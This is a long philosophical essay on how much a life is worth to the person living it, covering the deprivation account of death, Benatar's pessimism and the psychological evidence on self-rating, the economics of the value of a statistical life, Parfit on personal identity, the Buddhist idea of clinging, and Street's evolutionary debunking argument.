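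Nagel gives the example of an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented baby. His carers keep him fed and comfortable, and he does not mind his condition. It is still a catastrophe for him, but we can see this only by comparing his condition with the life he would otherwise have had. Nagel thinks death is bad for the same reason. On this view, called the deprivation account, a death is bad for a person to the extent that it makes her life as a whole worse than it would have been if she had not died then. The account is compatible with hedonism, since death prevents future pleasures.

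The account is easy to combine with Lee's neutrality. Suppose a woman would otherwise live to 90, and the contents of her life are worth 2 a year until she is 80 and 1 a year after that. If she dies at 40, she loses 90 (forty years worth 2 each and ten worth 1 each), whereas if she dies at 80, she loses 10. Both deaths are bad for her, and the earlier one is nine times as bad, even though the calculation assigns no value to being alive in itself.

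Now suppose that being alive is itself worth 1 a year. The losses rise to 140 and 20, so both deaths are worse, but the comparison between them hardly changes. When the years ahead are slightly bad, however, the two views disagree about whether death is a loss. If illness made her last ten years worth −0.5 each, then according to Lee she would be better off by 5 if she died at 80. If being alive adds 1 a year, she would be worse off by 5. A doctor who advised her to continue treatment because life is always precious would be relying on the extra 10 that being alive adds over those years.

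The deprivation account does not make every death bad, because it compares death with the life the person would otherwise have had. Kamm argues that Schubert's early death harmed him by preventing a better life, and that death can benefit someone who has only misery ahead. Critics reply that this comparison counts too many things as misfortunes. Most people's lives would have gone better if they had been geniuses, but nobody pities them for not being geniuses. Nagel suggests that missing out on something is a misfortune only if it was a realistic possibility. This leaves open whether we should regret not living to 800, but it hardly affects the case of the woman who dies at 40, since she could reasonably have expected most of the years she lost.

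Followers of Epicurus also ask *when* death is bad for the person who dies. Before she dies it has not happened, and afterwards she no longer exists to be worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reply is that it need not be bad for her at any particular time. Her life contained less good than it would have if she had not died when she did, and this is timelessly true, like the fact that six is less than seven. Nagel remarks that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, and asks when this was so. We can easily compare the two men even though they were never alive at the same time.

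### Lucretius and the years before birth

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, gave another argument that people have no reason to mind being dead. In *De Rerum Natura III*, he recalls the wars between Rome and Carthage, when the whole world shook and nobody knew who would rule it. People born later felt none of this, and he says they will feel just as little after they die. *Two Ancient and Unpersuasive Arguments About Death* (Blog of the APA, 2018) quotes a modern translation in which nature holds up the time before our birth as "a mirror" of the time after our death. We do not find the first frightening, so it seems inconsistent to fear the second.

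This might reassure people who fear death because they imagine it as a dark and unpleasant place. It helps less with the fear of losing good years, because the woman who dies at 40 loses another fifty. Nagel argues that nobody loses years by being born late. The woman could have lived longer, but she could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born a century before her would have been somebody else.

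Nagel was not satisfied with this answer. In a footnote he describes a fantasy of Robert Nozick's, in which people grow from spores that have existed for ages and normally hatch no more than a hundred years before they die. Then someone discovers how to make the spores hatch early, and the people born this way live for thousands of years. Someone who hatched at the usual time would have missed those extra years by being born too late. He might regret it, but probably not in the way that people dread death. Nagel concluded that the deprivation account leaves something out.

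The spores are a problem because the account compares whole lives. Forty more good years add the same amount to a life whether they come at the beginning or at the end, so someone who cared only about the total would mind a late birth as much as an early death. Derek Parfit thought people have a general bias towards the future, preferring good things to lie ahead and bad things to be over. He considered the bias unfortunate, because people without it could, in old age, take comfort from the pleasures they had already had. If he was right, part of what people feel about death doesn't depend on how much good they lose by dying.

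But there are reasons to care more about the years ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can carry out their plans only in the future. A mother who dies at 40 leaves a ten-year-old she had intended to bring up, and being born a decade earlier would not have helped her do it. If finishing what one has started is one of the goods in a life, an early death deprives her of something that a late birth does not. This would justify much of the difference in how people feel about the two, though perhaps not in someone who has finished everything he wanted to do and is just as frightened of death.

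### Which fear of death would be exaggerated?

If Lee and Raz are right, staying alive is worth only as much to a person as what the years ahead contain. A mother who dreads dying because she would not see her son grow up fears losing a real good, so her fear does not overstate the value of survival, however strong her attachment to him. But a man who thinks staying alive would matter just as much if he knew he had only misery ahead does overstate its value to him, because he values survival whatever his life contains.

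Most people's fear is probably a mixture of the two, and to separate them we would have to ask how the fear changes with people's prospects. Someone whose wish to live weakens as her illness gets worse, and returns when a new drug works, is responding to the goods she expects ahead. She can still be mistaken about how good her remaining years will be, since people may judge the contents of their own lives too favourably. Neutrality concerns only what a life is worth to the person living it. Lee allows that people may have a right to life even if neutrality is true, so a nurse cannot conclude from it that a patient with nothing good ahead of him deserves less respect.

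A man who mistakenly values survival unconditionally may live most of his life without the mistake affecting what he does. At 35, he has decades of good years ahead, which is an excellent reason to look both ways before crossing the road, even if it isn't the reason he would give. The mistake would begin to harm him at 85, if he asked his doctors for every treatment that could prolong a life in which he no longer found anything good.

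## Do people rate their own lives too highly?

An 85-year-old who asks for every treatment may think he still has plenty to enjoy. If he is right, he has a good reason to want the treatment, but he has to judge how good his own life is. The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better never to have been* (Benatar 2006) that people are very bad at this and systematically overestimate the quality of their lives. His larger conclusion is that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that people should stop having children. Most people think their lives are good, which is evidence against him, so he needs to show that their opinion is unreliable.

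### Optimism, adaptation and comparison

Psychologists often measure satisfaction by asking people how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I am satisfied with life". Most people report being fairly happy. Benatar offers three explanations for this other than their lives being good. People are optimistic, remembering good experiences more readily than bad ones and expecting too much of the future. They adapt to hardship, so their ratings recover even if the hardship remains. And they compare themselves with others, so they overlook whatever is bad in everyone's life. For example, living to a hundred seems a great success only because most people die sooner.

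Benatar concedes that only optimism always raises people's ratings of their own lives, as Trisel (2012) points out in *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering*. People also adapt to good things, so a woman who enjoys her new kitchen in March may have stopped noticing it by June. Comparing themselves with a richer sister can also make people dissatisfied.

So the argument depends mainly on optimism. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of various misfortunes, told them the average risk, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they expected. Punit Shah and colleagues replied in 2016 that the method can produce this pattern even in people with no bias.

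Trisel objects that researchers mostly studied students. In one leading journal, 67 percent of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates, as did 80 percent of the samples from other countries. Many Japanese students in later studies were pessimistic and expected bad events to happen to them more than to other people. Trisel concludes that the research shows only that many Western psychology undergraduates have an optimistic bias.

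That is probably too cautious now. In 2020 Ethan Zell and colleagues combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found that people rate themselves above average by about 0.78 standard deviations. But participants rated their traits and abilities, and someone who exaggerates his honesty need not exaggerate how well his life is going. Benatar does say that most people think the quality of their lives is above average. That could be literally true, because a very miserable minority would pull the average down. Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, instead describes the error as most people thinking they are happier than most people, which cannot be true of all of them.

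Baumeister (2001) reviewed a broad range of psychological research and concluded that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones, with hardly any exceptions. This is compatible with an optimistic memory, since an insult can hurt more than a compliment pleases and still fade sooner. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people barely notice what is wrong with their lives.

### Do people with disabilities overrate their lives?

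Marsh cites research suggesting that most bad events stop affecting people's feelings within about three months, and that people paralysed in car accidents are often happy again after a year. The best-known study of such accidents, which Philip Brickman and colleagues published in 1978, had less encouraging results. Its 29 paralysed participants rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average on a scale from 0 to 5, while the 22 people in a comparison group averaged 3.82. The paralysed group was clearly less happy, though its average was still above the middle of the scale, which surprised many readers.

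Later research followed the same people for years, including a 2007 study by Richard Lucas of 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who had developed a long-term disability. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the country and the severity of the disability, and recovered very little. This weakens Benatar's point about adaptation, which depends on people's ratings no longer reflecting their circumstances.

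Some people seem to adapt almost completely. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues compared 49 kidney patients on dialysis with 49 healthy people. Both groups carried small computers that prompted them to record their mood several times a day for a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. Because participants reported their moods as they had them, rosy memories cannot explain the result. When the healthy participants looked back on the week, they remembered their moods as worse than they had been, which is the opposite of what Benatar would predict.

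People disagree about what to conclude when someone with a serious disability says their life is good. Marsh thinks becoming paraplegic seems an objectively huge loss, and that people who stop minding such losses may overvalue their lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing disabled people's testimony as mere adaptation. Anyone who dismisses it this way must already believe that disability makes life worse, but the testimony is part of the evidence on that question.

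Outsiders are in a poor position to correct them. A healthy person imagining being unable to walk thinks about stairs and dancing, but someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years spends most of the day thinking about something else. A reader commenting on the philosophy blog post *Would the End of the World really be so Bad?* similarly warned against judging other people's happiness by imagining their lives. The post's author agreed that we might be wrong about quadriplegia but thought we are right that severe pain would make us very unhappy. That distinction seems sensible, because severe pain stays hard to ignore.

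The ratings themselves may be hard to compare. Marsh borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which a person who rates her life at six out of seven falls seriously ill. The illness changes her outlook and leaves her more satisfied, even if she is worse off. She may have changed what she means by a six. If so, she hasn't overrated anything, but we can't tell from her two ratings whether the illness made her life better or worse.

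### Does liking a life make it good?

David Velleman suggests another reason to trust people about their own lives. He thinks a person is usually the best judge of whether living on would be good for him, partly because merely liking something in his life can make it better for him. If so, a patient who has come to enjoy quiet afternoons that used to bore her has a better life, not just a better opinion of it. A hedonist would go further and say that if she feels as well as she did before her illness, she has lost only any pleasure she missed while adapting.

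Marsh accepts that people's attitudes count for something but denies that satisfaction is enough for a good life. He gives the example of a happy slave, whom most of us would want to free even if he said he was content. Another of his examples is less convincing. The Beatles dropped their original drummer before they became famous, and he is apparently glad, because he thinks he has been happier than he would have been in the band. Marsh says many people will see this as clear self-deception. But the drummer's happiness is real even if he is wrong about the life he missed, and underrating that life would not mean he overrates his own.

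### Benatar's own estimate

In *No life is good*, a short article on the Philosophy Press site, Benatar admits that people could exaggerate how good their lives are and still have good lives. So he also argues directly that life contains much more bad than good. The worst pains last longer than the best pleasures, and few people would accept an hour of the worst pain in return for an hour of the greatest pleasure. No benefit comes as easily as an injury, which can happen in a second and last for life. People also know only a tiny fraction of what there is to know.

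The offer of an hour of the worst pain for an hour of the greatest pleasure shows that the extremes are unequal, but not how much pain or pleasure a typical life contains. Most people never experience the worst pain possible. Trisel adds that everyday discomforts such as thirst protect us from harm, and that people born unable to feel pain often die in childhood. This is true, but useful pain is still unpleasant, so it counts among the bad things in a life even if we need it.

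Benatar's point about knowledge ignores a distinction he draws at the start of the article, between the claim that some lives are better than others and the claim that some lives are good. People who know very little of what there is to know could have better lives, but it does not follow that their lives aren't good. He makes the same mistake when he calls eighty years terrible compared with several thousand years of youthful vigour. In both cases he calls people's lives bad because imaginary ones are better, although he objects when people call their lives good because other people's are worse.

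Benatar anticipates the reply that we should judge human lives by human standards. He imagines a species called *Homo infortunatus*, whose members suffer even more than we do. They could not make their lives good by pointing out that anyone who suffered less would belong to another species. He is right about them, but their lives are bad because of how much they suffer. To conclude that human lives are also bad, we would have to show that we suffer enough to make them so.

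Marsh defends a more modest view as a possibility worth taking seriously: either people are often poorly placed to judge their own lives, or many lives are a thorough mixture of good and bad. The evidence supports these doubts better than it supports Benatar's general verdict. But people who are poorly placed to judge their lives may also rate them too low, which is a problem for the inflation claim.

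### The price of a small risk

People can be careless when they rate their lives out of seven, because their answer has no consequences for them. Economists look instead at what people will pay for safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $900 to remove it. On average the hazard would kill one of them, and together they would pay $9 million to prevent that. Economists call that $9 million the value of a statistical life.

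Governments use such figures to decide whether a safer junction or a new rule for lorries is worth the cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) recommends $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure to keep up with prices and real incomes, so the increase does not mean that Americans have become more valuable.

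Each of the 10,000 people has said what a very small risk is worth to her, not what a person is worth, and she could not produce $9 million to save herself. The answers also depend on how much money people have. In *The value of mortality risk reductions in Delhi, India*, Bhattacharya, Alberini and Cropper (2007) interviewed commuters and found that those with higher incomes would pay more for safer roads. For the commuters most exposed to traffic, the value of a statistical life was about $150,000 after adjusting for local prices, which reflects what else they needed the money for.

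John Broome, a philosopher who trained as an economist, warns in *The value of life in the social cost of carbon* (2024) that "value" can also mean goodness, so it is easy to mistake such a price for how much good saving a life does. He notes that US agencies use the same figure for every American, although rich people would pay more. The agencies have not always agreed about children, however. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US consumer safety agency decided in 2024 to count a child's life at twice the adult figure, but withdrew the decision in February 2026.

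### Paying for safety and accepting danger

People usually ask more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life* (Guria, Leung and colleagues, 2005) reported a survey in New Zealand that asked people to imagine moving house. In one question, they could move to an area just like their own, or to one where living was cheaper but their household's risk of death or injury on the roads was 20 percent higher. Another question offered safer roads but a higher cost of living. Interviewers changed the cost until each person found it hard to choose.

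In the group of 510 people whose two questions involved equal changes in risk, the median person wanted NZ$2,250 a year to accept the extra danger but would pay only NZ$275 a year for the extra safety. More than 90 people said no sum would be enough. Even after the researchers capped every answer at $20,000, the average was $6,280 for accepting the danger and $1,672 for buying the safety.

This looks like the endowment effect applied to safety. Guria and colleagues think it mostly reflects loss aversion, but they discuss other explanations. People may have no settled price for safety and make one up when asked. Some who refused every sum may have been protesting the idea that a government would let roads become more dangerous.

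Taken literally, refusing any sum is hard to reconcile with how people live. As the researchers note, most people know that driving is riskier than taking the bus, but they drive anyway because it is quicker. Someone who drives to save ten minutes but would not accept a slightly larger risk for a million dollars is inconsistent, though this does not show which choice is wrong.

The gap may also be smaller when people make real choices. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014), in *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates*, studied people who changed jobs and found no statistically significant difference between the two prices. Their main estimates of the value of a statistical life were $7.7 million and $8.3 million in 2001 dollars. However, this kind of evidence may miss people who would not take a dangerous job at any wage, who are most like the New Zealanders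 who refused.

Using the higher dollar value for new dangers can lead to more deaths. In an example from Guria and colleagues, a government could scrap a safety rule, which would lead to 10 deaths but save $80 million, and spend the money on a project that prevents 30 deaths. If the government values each life at $4 million, the 10 deaths count as a $40 million loss, and it should scrap the rule. If it uses $10 million because people hate to lose safety they already have, the loss is $100 million, so it keeps the rule, and 20 more people die than if it had scrapped it.

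### Why would nobody sell a whole life?

Most people would refuse any sum of money in return for certain death. Broome (1978), in *Trying to value a life*, explains this by the fact that money is no use to the dead, so the refusal doesn't prove that people inflate the value of their lives by considering it infinite. Similarly, no number of roses might be enough to make up for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that fine weather is infinitely valuable. Broome thinks money is a poor measure of death, just as roses are a poor measure of large losses.

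His later lecture, *How to value a person's life* (Broome 2022), explains why the price rises faster than the risk. The more likely a woman is to die, the less likely she is to spend the compensation, so each dollar is worth less to her. We can see the effect by supposing that her life is worth $9 million to her, that every extra dollar is as useful as the last, and that money is worthless to her if she dies. Let V be the value of her life, p the risk and c the smallest payment she would accept. She is indifferent when

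(1 − p) × (V + c) = V

which means that c = pV / (1 − p). The payments are then:

| Risk of death | Smallest payment she would accept |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $900.09 |
| 1 in 2 | $9 million |
| 9 in 10 | $81 million |
| 99 in 100 | $891 million |
| Certain death | No sum is enough |

Her life is worth $9 million to her in every row. She refuses every offer in the last row because she could not spend the money, so her refusal is no evidence that she overrates her life.

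But this cannot explain the answers from New Zealand. The woman would pay $900 to remove the smallest risk and accept $900.09 to bear it, a gap of nine cents. The median New Zealander's two prices were nearly two thousand dollars apart for a change in an already small risk. A gap that large has to come from loss aversion, confusion or protest.

Broome's explanation also assumes that the victim cannot leave the money to anyone. A father who could leave $50 million to his children might still refuse to die for it. He would be weighing what the money could do for them against his remaining years and their years with him. He may well be right to refuse, since most children would rather have their father than the money.

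Broome uses the same point against the value of a statistical life. Suppose a project will certainly kill some people, and a computer has put their names in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone faces only a small risk and will accept a modest payment. If someone opens it, the people on the list will refuse every offer. Broome thinks a government that approves the project before anyone looks is taking advantage of people's ignorance. He accepts that a project that relieved the suffering of millions might be worth a death, but concludes that we cannot use compensation to identify such projects.

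In the 2022 lecture, Broome suggests that by default we should measure the benefit of extending a life by the total well-being in the extra years. He allows that people can misjudge how good their own lives are. He also notes that older people may pay as much for safety as younger people do, although they have fewer years to lose. A man of 85 with $200,000 in the bank has little time left to spend it, so he gives up less than a young man would by spending it on treatment. His willingness to pay therefore need not reflect an irrational attachment to life.

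### Which kinds of overrating are real?

There is fairly good evidence that people overrate themselves compared with others, and some evidence that they expect too few misfortunes. Someone who does both may expect the next twenty years to go better than they will, and so overestimate what they would lose by dying. We have much less reason to think that people are wrong about how they feel from day to day, or that they overrate their lives when they refuse to sell them.

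Optimism is also different from attachment. Someone can be deeply attached to life and still take a gloomy view of it. Attachment and optimism can have opposite effects on what people pay for safety. Someone strongly attached to life should pay a lot for a safer car, but an optimist who believes that accidents happen to other drivers will see little reason to buy one. If many people are this optimistic, the prices they pay for safety may understate how much they value their lives.

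## Does the source of the fear of death show that it is mistaken?

Most people refuse to sell their lives at any price, and we have seen that this does not show they value them too highly. A critic of attachment can instead make a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief or feeling deserves less trust because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is correct. Some critics trace people's concern for their own survival to a false idea of the self, and others trace it to natural selection.

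### Dividing a person in two

In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) summed up his work on the self by claiming that most people have strong beliefs about what their own continued existence involves, that these beliefs are false, and that giving them up might change some of their emotions and moral principles.

One of these beliefs is that survival is all or nothing. A patient facing a strange operation asks whether the person who wakes up will be her, and assumes that the answer must be yes or no. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, questions this with a series of imaginary operations. In each one, surgeons replace more of your cells than in the one before and make the result less like you, until in the last they build a copy of Greta Garbo. The person who wakes up after the first operation is clearly you, and the copy of Garbo clearly isn't. If the answer is always yes or no, then somewhere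 in between, replacing a few more cells makes the difference between your living and your dying.

Parfit finds this very hard to believe unless people have souls, or something like them, and he sees no good evidence that they do. He concludes that a person's existence just consists in there being a body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences. In the middle cases, you could know everything that was going to happen and still not know whether to call the result "you". Similarly, someone who has replaced half the parts of his stereo knows what he has done, even if he can't say whether it is the same stereo.

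Most people would still insist that it matters enormously whether they will be the one who wakes up. Parfit's argument from division denies this:

1. People have survived strokes and injuries that cost them the use of half their brain. Suppose that either half of your brain could support your memories and character by itself.
2. If surgeons destroyed one half and moved the other into a body just like yours, you would survive.
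3. If they moved each half into a different body, two people would wake up, each with your memories and character.
4. You can't be both of them, because they are two people. Nothing makes you one of them rather than the other.
5. Your relation to each of them is just like your relation to the single survivor in step 2, and that relation contained everything that matters in survival.
6. So you keep what matters even though neither of them is you, and identity is not what matters.

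The obvious objection is that you are missing after the division. Parfit answers with an imaginary community in which all children are twins. A child who loses its twin suffers lasting psychological damage, so parents think it very important for a child to have one. Then some mothers start having triplets. Strictly speaking, these children have no twin, but only because each has two siblings instead of one, so nobody should be alarmed. Division would cause problems, such as two people wanting to go home to the same husband, but these are very different from the problem of being dead because they come from having one survivor too many.

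Parfit thinks that if identity doesn't matter, most of what does matter is the psychological links of memory, intention and character between a person now and somebody later. He ends the essay by applying this to his own death. After a certain time, no thoughts or experiences will have the right connections to his present ones. He writes that when he puts it like this, "my death seems to disappear".

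Parfit holds that reality matters and our descriptions of it do not, so it is hard to see why describing death in drier words should make it less bad. He is also describing the end of the connections that he says matter. A mother who dies at 40 leaves behind nobody who remembers her life from the inside or will carry out her plans for her son. The argument from division gives her a good reason to be less afraid of dividing, and may bear on copies of minds, but it gives her much less reason to be calm about an ordinary death.

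In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit imagines a machine that destroys your body, sends a record of it to Mars, and builds an exact replica there. Many people think this would be nearly as bad as dying, because the replica would lack some further fact that would make it them. Parfit replies that the person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow will lack it too, because there is no such fact. He concludes that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a replica. This could make people fear the machine less or value ordinary survival less. The comparison doesn't show which valuation should change, just as the gap between what owners ask for a mug and what buyers offer doesn't show which price should change.

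Parfit thinks that one kind of concern loses its basis. A father may care more about his son's pain than about his own, but he can't dread it the way he dreads his own future pain. Parfit suspects that this dread depends on imagining that a deep, simple self will be there to feel the pain.

### Clinging

Parfit calls the Buddha the first philosopher to deny that such a self exists. In one of the Buddhist texts he quotes, a monk tells a king that "Nagasena" is only a name, because there is no person for it to refer to. Early Buddhist texts distinguish four kinds of clinging: to sensual pleasures, to views, to rules and observances, and to the idea of a self. According to one discourse, other teachers may understand the first three but not the last. *On the effectiveness of Buddhist view of life and death* explains that Buddhists trace suffering to attachment to a permanent, controlling self,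 and that this attachment also produces intense fear as death approaches. On this view, someone who gave up the attachment would lose the fear.

This account contains two criticisms of clinging, that it hurts and that it rests on a mistake. A woman who clings to her opinions suffers whenever somebody challenges them. That may be a good reason to hold them more lightly, but they could all be true. As with Epictetus's advice to parents, the pain of losing something has no bearing on how much it is worth. The second criticism is much more serious when people cling to a self, because on the Buddhist view the self they are trying to protect does not exist.

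### Does self-concern need a deep self?

Mark Johnston, an influential critic of Parfit, accepts that there is no soul but denies that ordinary self-concern was ever about one. Bělohrad (2014) explains in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?* that Johnston places concern for one's own future among a family of concerns that start with oneself and extend to friends, relatives and neighbours, all of whom people care about for their own sake. A woman may care about her friends without a theory of what friends ultimately consist of, and she may likewise care about next year because she will be there. On his view, each of these concerns is reasonable until something casts doubt on it in particular, and she can't doubt them all at once.

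Suppose a man believes that the stars chose his wife. If he stops believing in astrology, he loses an explanation of his marriage, but he still has his wife and nearly all his reasons for loving her. If Johnston is right, people who stop believing in a deep self are in much the same position.

Parfit replies that if a person's survival just consists in certain other facts, then only those other facts can matter. In his example, surgeons have to replace all your diseased brain cells with healthy copies. They could do it in a hundred stages, inserting each batch of copies before removing more of the old cells, or they could remove all the diseased cells before inserting any copies. Some philosophers would say that you survive the first operation but not the second. Yet the operations differ only in the order of the steps, and Parfit can't believe that this matters as much as life and death.

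Johnston thinks this style of argument proves too much, because if everything consists of particles and no particle matters in itself, it would follow that nothing matters. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, discusses the replies that followed. Parfit restricts his principle to cases where the further fact is only a matter of concepts. If you know that a small group of trees is growing on a hill, you learn nothing new about the hill when told there is a copse on it. But if you knew how every particle in a friend's body was moving, you would still have something to learn about her. Johnston answers that we need evidence to rule out souls, and can't do it just by thinking about the concept of a person. Hidalgo believes that this answer defeats Parfit, and that a more radical Buddhist view is easier to defend. But Parfit could accept that ruling out souls takes evidence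 and still say that, once they are ruled out, the remaining questions about who is who are questions about words.

Johnston's best example is a machine that makes perfect copies of astronauts for a mission from which nobody will return. The machine leaves each original slightly disoriented, with some memory loss, so the copy is more like the earlier astronaut than the original is. If psychological connections are what matter, an astronaut who knows this in advance should plan to go herself and leave the copy at home. Almost anyone would rather send the copy. Parfit can say that this preference is part of the illusion he is trying to remove. It is harder for Parfit to explain why her friend would also want her to stay, since the friend has no fear for his own survival and the copy remembers their holidays together slightly better than she does.

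Bělohrad finds Johnston's account reasonable for ordinary cases but thinks it doesn't work in hard ones. A man with early dementia who is deciding on his future care can't settle how much to worry about the later patient by saying "it will be me", because informed people disagree about whether that patient will be him. This is a gap in the account, but it makes little difference to a healthy woman who is afraid of dying next year.

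### What happened when people gave up the belief

If the fear of death rests on belief in a lasting self, people who reject that belief should be less afraid. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) with Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans who were mostly Christian or nonreligious.

The 520 participants first rated how strongly they agreed that some core of the self stays exactly the same throughout life. They also rated how connected they would be to their future selves, from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). Across ratings for one week, one year and five years ahead, the Americans averaged 79 and the monastics 6. All 60 monastics answered 0 for five years ahead.

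A larger sample of 1,585 people completed a questionnaire about what frightened them about dying in a year. Four of its 31 items concerned the destruction of the self. In another task, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same illness. The researchers varied how much longer the stranger would live, from a month or less to more than five years.

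| Group | Belief in a lasting core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Would keep the medicine even if the stranger gained more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| American Christians | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31% |

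Nichols and colleagues had predicted that the monastics would be less afraid and more generous than the others, but found the opposite. The monastics' scores on the whole questionnaire were similar to those of most other groups, but they were by far the most afraid of losing the self, even though they said they didn't have one. When the researchers asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, the scholars' average for this fear was only 2.23. And 95 percent of the monastics said that the absence of a lasting self helped reassure them about death.

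The researchers suspect that the monastics reject the self in theory but still feel its presence whenever they remember their past or imagine their future. Buddhist philosophers have long held that reflection can remove a belief in the self that comes from religious or philosophical teaching, but that only prolonged meditation can remove the inborn sense of one. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so the results show that accepting the doctrine isn't enough, not that Buddhist practice fails. Their training may also have made death more vivid to them. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study, describes Tibetan Buddhists as fearing death because they understand it intimately, and as using the thought of it to combat desire and attachment.

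The answers about the medicine are harder to interpret. Some monastics may have thought they could do more good with six months than a random stranger could with five years. The researchers also did not ask lay Buddhists this question, and they might have answered the same way.

Among the other groups, the Hindus and Americans believed in a core self much more strongly than the lay Tibetans and the Bhutanese did, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they feared its destruction. If the belief caused the fear, the Hindus and Americans should have been more afraid. Perhaps everyone has the same inborn sense of self whatever they say they believe, as the researchers suggest about the monastics. In that case, the fear comes from that sense and not from the theory that Parfit refutes. Johnston could explain the scores more simply, since he thinks that people's concern for themselves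 never depended on a theory.

The comparison calls for caution, because these cultures differ in many other ways and the questions may not have meant the same thing to everyone. Two thirds of the Hindus ticked "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway" as a comfort, although Hindus on average agreed that a core self does stay the same. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* notes, in discussing the study, that even if a less self-centred attitude to death were rational, it might not console anyone. The monastics' fear is evidence about whether such an attitude consoles people, but it doesn't settle whether they have anything to be afraid of.

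The blogger Holden Karnofsky says in *What counts as death?* that, in an important sense, he stops existing at every moment and a new person replaces him. He cares about his future selves for the same sorts of reasons that he cares about his friends, and thinks he probably lacks the kind of fear of death that most people have. He still thinks his death would be bad, mainly because it would end his projects and relationships.

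In *My attitude towards death*, Richard Ngo also finds that thought experiments about duplicates count strongly against the idea that a single thread of experience makes him who he is, though he hesitates to dismiss it completely. But part of him has been very afraid of death since primary school, and he has learned to suppress that fear without getting rid of it. He wonders whether people who lose their fear by rethinking identity have corrected a factual error or changed what they value. If they had only corrected a factual error, we might expect Ngo's fear to have faded too, since he accepts most of the same facts as Karnofsky.

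### Bred to be afraid

Ngo suggests that we have our intuitions about duplicates because our ancestors never met any. In one online discussion, a commenter made a similar claim about the fear of death. He said that he feared death because evolution had bred him to, and that it was irrational to give such inborn values much weight. His example was the wish to have one's body frozen after death. He thought the world might well gain more from a new mind than from an old frozen one, and that using reason to serve inherited values was like using modern engineering to build a temple to Neptune for the good of shipping.

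Another reader replied that the faculty we use to criticise our inborn values evolved too, so rejecting them doesn't free anyone from evolution. The reader also asked why anyone should prefer a world without him to one that included him and was just as good in every other way.

The reply shows that an evolutionary origin can't be enough to discredit anything. Our eyes evolved, and we are right to trust them when we cross a road. But the commenter could point out a difference. Ancestors who could see where the leopard really was left more descendants than those who couldn't, so natural selection favoured accurate eyes. Ancestors who were afraid of dying would have left more descendants whether or not death was bad for them. The argument needs this difference as a premise. In 2011 the philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of such arguments, which we can adapt to survival:

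1. Evolution explains why people believe that their own survival matters so much.
2. Evolution would have given them this belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief is unjustified, unless people have some other reason to hold it.

The conclusion is about whether the belief is supported, not whether it is true. The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated this with pills that make people believe things about Napoleon. Suppose you discover that you believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo only because somebody slipped you such a pill. You can no longer rely on the belief, but Napoleon did lose, as you could confirm in any history book.

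People who fear death often have evidence besides the fear that death would be bad for them. A mother who died at 40 would lose good years with her son and her friends, and those years give her a reason to live that doesn't depend on her fear. If the fear were her only evidence that dying then would be bad for her, the debunking argument would leave her with none.

A determined critic will answer that natural selection also explains why she values her son and her friends. That may be so, but then the argument casts doubt on far more than the fear of death, including her attachment to them.

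### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street developed the argument on this scale in 2006. Her examples of judgments that evolution has encouraged include that we have reason to promote our survival and help our relatives, and that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. We can imagine creatures who think the reverse and treat their own survival as a reason against a plan, but few of them would have lived long enough to pass on that tendency.

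Street uses this to pose a dilemma for realists, who think that facts about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Realists might say that natural selection had no connection with these facts. In that case it shaped our values for reasons unrelated to the truth about value, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if we had ended up anywhere near that truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Or realists might say that there is a connection, because ancestors who grasped the truth about value did better as a result. Street thinks this is poor science. A father who feels that he must feed his child will keep the child alive whether or not there is an independent fact that he must, so biologists can explain the feeling without mentioning such a fact.

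Street concludes that realism is false and that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. She does not conclude that survival is worthless or that parents should care less about their children. Her argument is therefore hard to use as evidence that attachment inflates the value of a life. A critic who remains a realist and accepts that our values are unconnected to the independent truth about value must also accept that nobody has a reliable idea of what a life is worth, including the commenter who ranked new minds above frozen ones. If the critic instead gives up realism, as Street does, there is no independent value for people's attitudes to overstate.

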